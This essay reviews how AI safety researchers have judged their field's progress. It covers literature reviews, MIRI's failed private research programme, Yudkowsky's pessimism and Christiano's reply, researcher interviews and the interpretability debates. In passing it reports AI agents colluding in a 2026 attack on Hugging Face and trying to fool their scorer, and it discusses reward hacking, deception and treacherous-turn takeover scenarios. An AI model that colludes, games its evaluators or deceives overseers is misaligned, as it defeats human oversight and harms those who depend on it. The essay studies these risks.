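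## How safety researchers judged their own progress

Nobody can directly measure how much AI safety research has reduced the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so safety researchers have judged their progress by comparing papers with budgets, mapping who works on what, interviewing one another and, less often, checking old predictions. Some of the harshest reviews of the field came from people within it, though critics complained that its researchers mostly talked to one another.

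### Reviewing the literature

A donor writing under the name Larks reviewed the field's research every year from 2016 to 2021. His *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* compares the task to a securities analyst's work. He read what each organization had published that year and asked whether it was a good return on the organization's budget. He also compared savings with planned spending, since a group that can pay its staff for two years needs a donation less urgently than one that will run out of money within months.

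In an early edition, Larks wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and had subjectively weighed output against resources. He thought MIRI was a long-shot bet on one particular view of the future, but basically irreplaceable if that view was correct.

This method favours organizations that publish steadily, and it fails when one stops publishing. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its research private. That December, Larks, who had donated to MIRI for years, wrote that he could not in good faith give again that year because it disclosed so little.

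One reader valued Larks’ *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison* as an overview of papers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2018 Larks was reading more widely and covering several more groups. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review* called merely summarizing a year's output "a heroic undertaking", and Larks stopped writing the reviews after the 2021 edition.

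In 2023, Gavin Leech and others began a series of reviews with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. It sorted research by agenda, meaning a group of projects with similar methods and aims, and gave funding and staff numbers as a rough guide to each agenda's size. It was not mainly meant to direct donations. The first edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research, the consultancy that produced the 2025 edition, attributed the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search, so the link counts are a poor measure of growth.

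The reviewers called their work shallow because they were not specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry. For 2025 they collected more than 3,000 links, used language models to sort them, checked the results by hand and asked 50 researchers to look over the parts they knew best. They also replaced the earlier editions' main division, between controlling AI and understanding it, with one between black-box methods, which work with a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which look inside the model. They gave evaluations a separate section because there were now so many of them.

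The 2025 review recorded how each agenda was supposed to reduce risk, who had criticized it, and how hard alignment could be before the agenda stopped helping, rather than ranking organizations. In an optimistic case, a model's written reasoning is honest and deception is difficult to learn. In the worst case, models commonly seek power and send one another hidden messages. Recording these details is more informative than measuring output per dollar, because a method can work as promised and still be useless if alignment is harder than its inventors assumed. But the review mostly covered work that was already clear enough to publish, and the reviewers found that technical critiques were fairly rare.

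### MIRI's private research

In 2017, MIRI began a new research programme to look for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the start. Gradient descent trains neural networks through many small adjustments. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the programme's goal as "deconfusion", or becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn to reason about it clearly because later mathematicians worked out the concepts.

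Soares gave two main reasons for MIRI's secrecy. The first was that nobody could predict whether an insight would also make AI more capable. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation, makes computing safer without making it faster. Probability theory can't itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it helped people invent programs that can. MIRI did not know which its own ideas would resemble. The second was that researchers had been avoiding ideas they might later regret publishing, and said they thought more freely in closed meetings.

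He expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, but thought the research would still go faster overall. He reported that he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." He wrote of the new programme that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI's main research project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether this was because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. He also thought progress had been too slow, given how soon they believed AGI might arrive. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, and some of the project's staff left.

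Few research organizations admit a failure so plainly. But MIRI had published little of the work, so outsiders couldn't tell which of the three explanations was right, and anyone who tries something similar may repeat the same mistakes. In comments on a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee called the research push absolutely the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing. An ambitious project can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. This defence would be more convincing if MIRI had said in 2018 how likely it thought failure was and what results would count as success.

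### "Death with Dignity" and *AGI Ruin*

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". A colleague later explained, with his approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was not. Yudkowsky thought that humanity would almost certainly not survive AI and that nobody had a plan that could work. He proposed that people measure their efforts by the logarithm of the odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, this is

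log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the log odds of humanity's survival. On this measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, so someone who expects to fail can still count a small improvement as an achievement. Yudkowsky also wanted to discourage people from adopting comforting assumptions just to stay motivated, or from acting unethically out of desperation.

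Some readers of the essay decided to work on alignment because they now believed that no expert had the problem under control. A reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, objected that the essay's framing was depressing and would make the reply's author less effective. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player, and a good player plays as if it will come. MIRI's own researchers disagreed more than the essay suggested. Only five had responded to a survey the year before, and their estimates of the chance that misaligned AI would ruin most of the future's value ranged from 66% to 98%.

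Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than 40 points. His central reason was that people have to align the first dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He expected ordinary science to solve alignment if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, and he thought the solution might look simple afterwards. He compared this to neural networks, which for decades used a function called the sigmoid before researchers discovered that a simpler one, the ReLU, worked better. He expected the first attempt at aligning a superintelligence to rely on similarly inferior methods because researchers would not yet have found the better ones.

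#### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano answered point by point later that month and agreed with more than many readers expected. He thought that AI might well take control from humanity permanently, that experts might not agree about the danger until it was already large, and that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties.

His most important objection was to the argument about the first try. He accepted that people must get the critical attempt right, but thought they could learn useful things beforehand. Researchers can study small alignment failures in weaker systems, find out which methods work and improve them, as engineers do in other fields. He worried that nothing forces a company to finish this work before it builds AGI, which makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists.

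Christiano also expected AI to get better at research gradually. He thought that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with technology no human understands, weaker AIs would already have been speeding up research, including alignment research. He also expected people to find this work easier to check than to do themselves. He thought Yudkowsky raised good considerations but was too pessimistic about interpretability and stated his conclusions with far more confidence than the arguments supported.

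The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 fits Christiano's account of how failures would appear, since it came long before any AI could take over the world and investigators could learn from it. His worry about institutions also proved justified, because OpenAI kept working toward recursive self-improvement before it had solved alignment. It is still unclear whether lessons from such failures will apply to a superintelligence, the question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most.

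### From research to public argument

MIRI gave up most of its outreach in 2013 to do mathematics, and in 2018 Soares wrote that it was not trying to influence anyone. MIRI reversed this in its 2024 strategy, where it expected to give policy and communications a higher priority than research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development "for a very long time" (MIRI, 2024).

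Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies grow modern AI through training instead of designing it piece by piece, so they cannot choose what it will want, and that a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. They call for an international ban. The MIRI employee who had called the failed research push the right bet described the book as a "slam dunk". The book became a bestseller, which shows how far its argument spread but not whether it is correct. Its effect on policy is also hard to isolate, because AI agents had already attacked a real company by the time politicians proposed bans in 2026.

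### What 17 researchers thought had gone wrong

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 people on behalf of FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, between March 2023 and February 2024. They included Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda, Ajeya Cotra, the academics David Krueger and Gillian Hadfield, and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. McLean looked for senior people he could easily reach who had varied opinions and backgrounds. He also approached MIRI, but nobody there was available, so many of the criticisms of MIRI went unanswered.

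Seven of the 17 accepted, to some degree, the familiar story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. Alex Turner of Google DeepMind thought an AI might take over, but only because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and worried more about extreme, permanent inequality, which she put at about 5%. Hadfield feared that banks, courts and other institutions would hand work to AI systems that don't reliably follow social rules, until people stopped trusting those institutions. Daniel Filan imagined an economy that no longer needed people, who would end up in something like a wildlife preserve.

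The interviewees also named a wide range of mistakes:

| Mistake | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract arguments about AI risk | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the public | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Doing research that was too theoretical | 4 |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 |
| Being too close to the AI companies | 3 |
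| Campaigning for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting policy and public opinion | 3 |

The numbers are minimums, because McLean did not ask everyone about every subject. They also don't show where respondents disagreed. Four people thought some advocates sounded too extreme, while Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. One person supported a pause. The founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is part of the dispute over whether safety researchers sped up AI. Filan said of it that if climate activists had founded the three largest oil companies, we would suspect a mistake.

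Discussing MIRI's secrecy, Cotra argued that secret results are probably weak, because they have had little outside criticism and because good results are tempting to share. MIRI's 2020 admission is consistent with this. Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI, defended its theoretical research. He argued that when MIRI did most of it, there were no highly capable general models to experiment on, so theory was the best option available. By the time of the interviews, he thought the best work was all empirical. His argument is a fair defence of starting with theory, but it does not explain why MIRI was still looking for an alternative to neural networks in 2020, when GPT-3 already existed.

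### Did interpretability absorb too many people?

When McLean asked which research would reduce the risk most, the most popular answer was mechanistic interpretability, which six people chose and two others spoke against. Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely, because a developer who changes the training has no other reliable way to learn whether the change made a deceptive model more or less likely. Nanda called it "big if true". Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wanted more people to work on black-box tests instead. Cotra thought such tests might provide up to 85% of what was needed, and that interpretability attracted people who hoped for 100% but might not have time to reach it.

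By late 2025 Nanda had given up on complete understanding, and critics such as Dan Hendrycks thought the field had put too much into interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) gives a rough measure of that effort, listing about 200 outputs under interpretability and about 220 under all black-box methods together. The largest interpretability agenda, with 44 outputs, was the search for features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which Google DeepMind had cut back on that March. The review lists only three outputs under the pragmatic approach that Nanda now preferred, partly because the approach was new.

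These figures exaggerate interpretability's share of the workforce. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents at AI companies work on "iterative alignment", its name for repeatedly adjusting models until they behave better. Stephen McAleese counted fewer than a fifth as many safety researchers at the companies because he left out most of the people who do this work. The review lists just 18 outputs for iterative alignment, so most of the work apparently leads to products rather than papers. The complaint about interpretability is therefore strongest against one popular method, or against independent researchers and students, who have more freedom to choose a subject than a company's training team does.

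### Do incentives discourage ambitious work?

Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that researchers choose projects they know will succeed and lead to a paper, which "rules out all real research". Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, was similarly critical in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He found very little research that both addressed the core difficulties and had a plan for solving them within five years. He did not blame OpenAI, which had about seven people on its scalable alignment team and wanted to hire more.

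The field has grown much larger since then, but the incentives remain, especially for fellows who need a result within months. According to the 2025 review, even the largest agenda, iterative alignment, depends on several hopeful assumptions, including that dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that models cannot easily deceive people without practice. If one of these is false, hundreds of people may be improving methods that will fail when they are most needed.

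Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, disagrees about what kind of work is missing. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he doubted that solving alignment requires "one clever idea". He wanted researchers to run many rounds of experiments to find ways of using more computing power to improve honesty, monitoring and obedience. On this view, a series of modest papers would solve the problem, and the incentives do less harm.

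Both sides often cite MIRI's private programme. It was ambitious and largely free of pressure to publish, but it produced almost nothing. This suggests that freedom from bad incentives isn't enough, though it was a single attempt by a small group. Emergent misalignment, the most surprising result of 2025, came from a short experiment that most machine learning researchers could have run. Richard Ngo, another of McLean's interviewees, would probably not be surprised by this. He argued that research which improves basic understanding helps in ways nobody can plan, and he preferred it to work designed around a detailed story of how it will save the world.

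### Is good behaviour evidence of progress?

Most of the time, language models do what people ask and refuse requests for help with serious crimes. Barak argued in March 2026 that, by several measures, models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable. He thought the improvement was still too slow, because people were trusting models with more important work. If a company's agents do 1,000 tasks a day and misbehave in one out of 1,000, the company has one incident a day. If the next model misbehaves a tenth as often but does 100 times as many tasks, the company has ten incidents a day, and each may do more damage.

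Barak considered the absence of "very significant scheming or collusion" perhaps the most important good news, because it meant that companies could use models to monitor other models. The attack on Hugging Face that July, in which hundreds of agents colluded, seriously weakened his argument but did not completely refute it, because the agents had not been acting as monitors. Barak had also warned that if models started to scheme, researchers would struggle even to measure their alignment, because the models already understood so much about their situation.

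Good behaviour is fairly strong evidence that developers have learned to shape what a model does in ordinary use, but weak evidence that it will act the same way when the stakes are higher. In Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario, the AI also behaves well at first. Hubinger's public statement in September 2026 that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence is therefore compatible with Barak's graphs.

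### Checking the predictions

Many of the field's older forecasts are too vague to score. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI wrote that smarter-than-human AI could be 15 years away or 150. The statement was honest about the uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fit it.

The field's prediction about reward hacking was more specific. The same appeal warned that developers would have to rely on imperfect proxies for what they want, which would give AI systems incentives to act against people's real objectives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* added in 2016 that a capable agent might get around a trip wire, much as the agents in the Hugging Face attack later tried to fool their scorer. Researchers had described the mechanism a decade in advance, though nobody had predicted when or how often this would happen.

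Safety researchers were mostly wrong about what kind of AI would become general first. Filan recalled that many people once expected it to resemble AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned to beat the best human Go players. They imagined an agent that would become intelligent by pursuing a goal and would know little about people beyond what its designers could specify. Language models instead learned from human writing, and understood ordinary requests before they could carry out long plans. Turner pointed out that, unlike a genie that takes every wish literally, these models usually write the short program a user has in mind from a request of a few words.

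The mistake damages the main arguments less than Turner suggests. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also worried about machines that understand what people want but pursue other goals, and a treacherous turn requires such understanding. The mistake did more harm to research, because MIRI spent years studying idealized agents that had little in common with the systems companies built.

Companies have since trained language models with much more reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which brings the models closer to the older picture of AI. Turner had objected to Bostrom's claim that such training inevitably produces a machine that seeks reward, but accepted that some systems might seek it. Christiano's 2026 warning was partly about this kind of training. Filan had warned McLean against assuming that language models were the final form of AI just because everyone was excited about them. Filan guessed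 that AGI would differ from language models about as much as they differ from AlphaGo.
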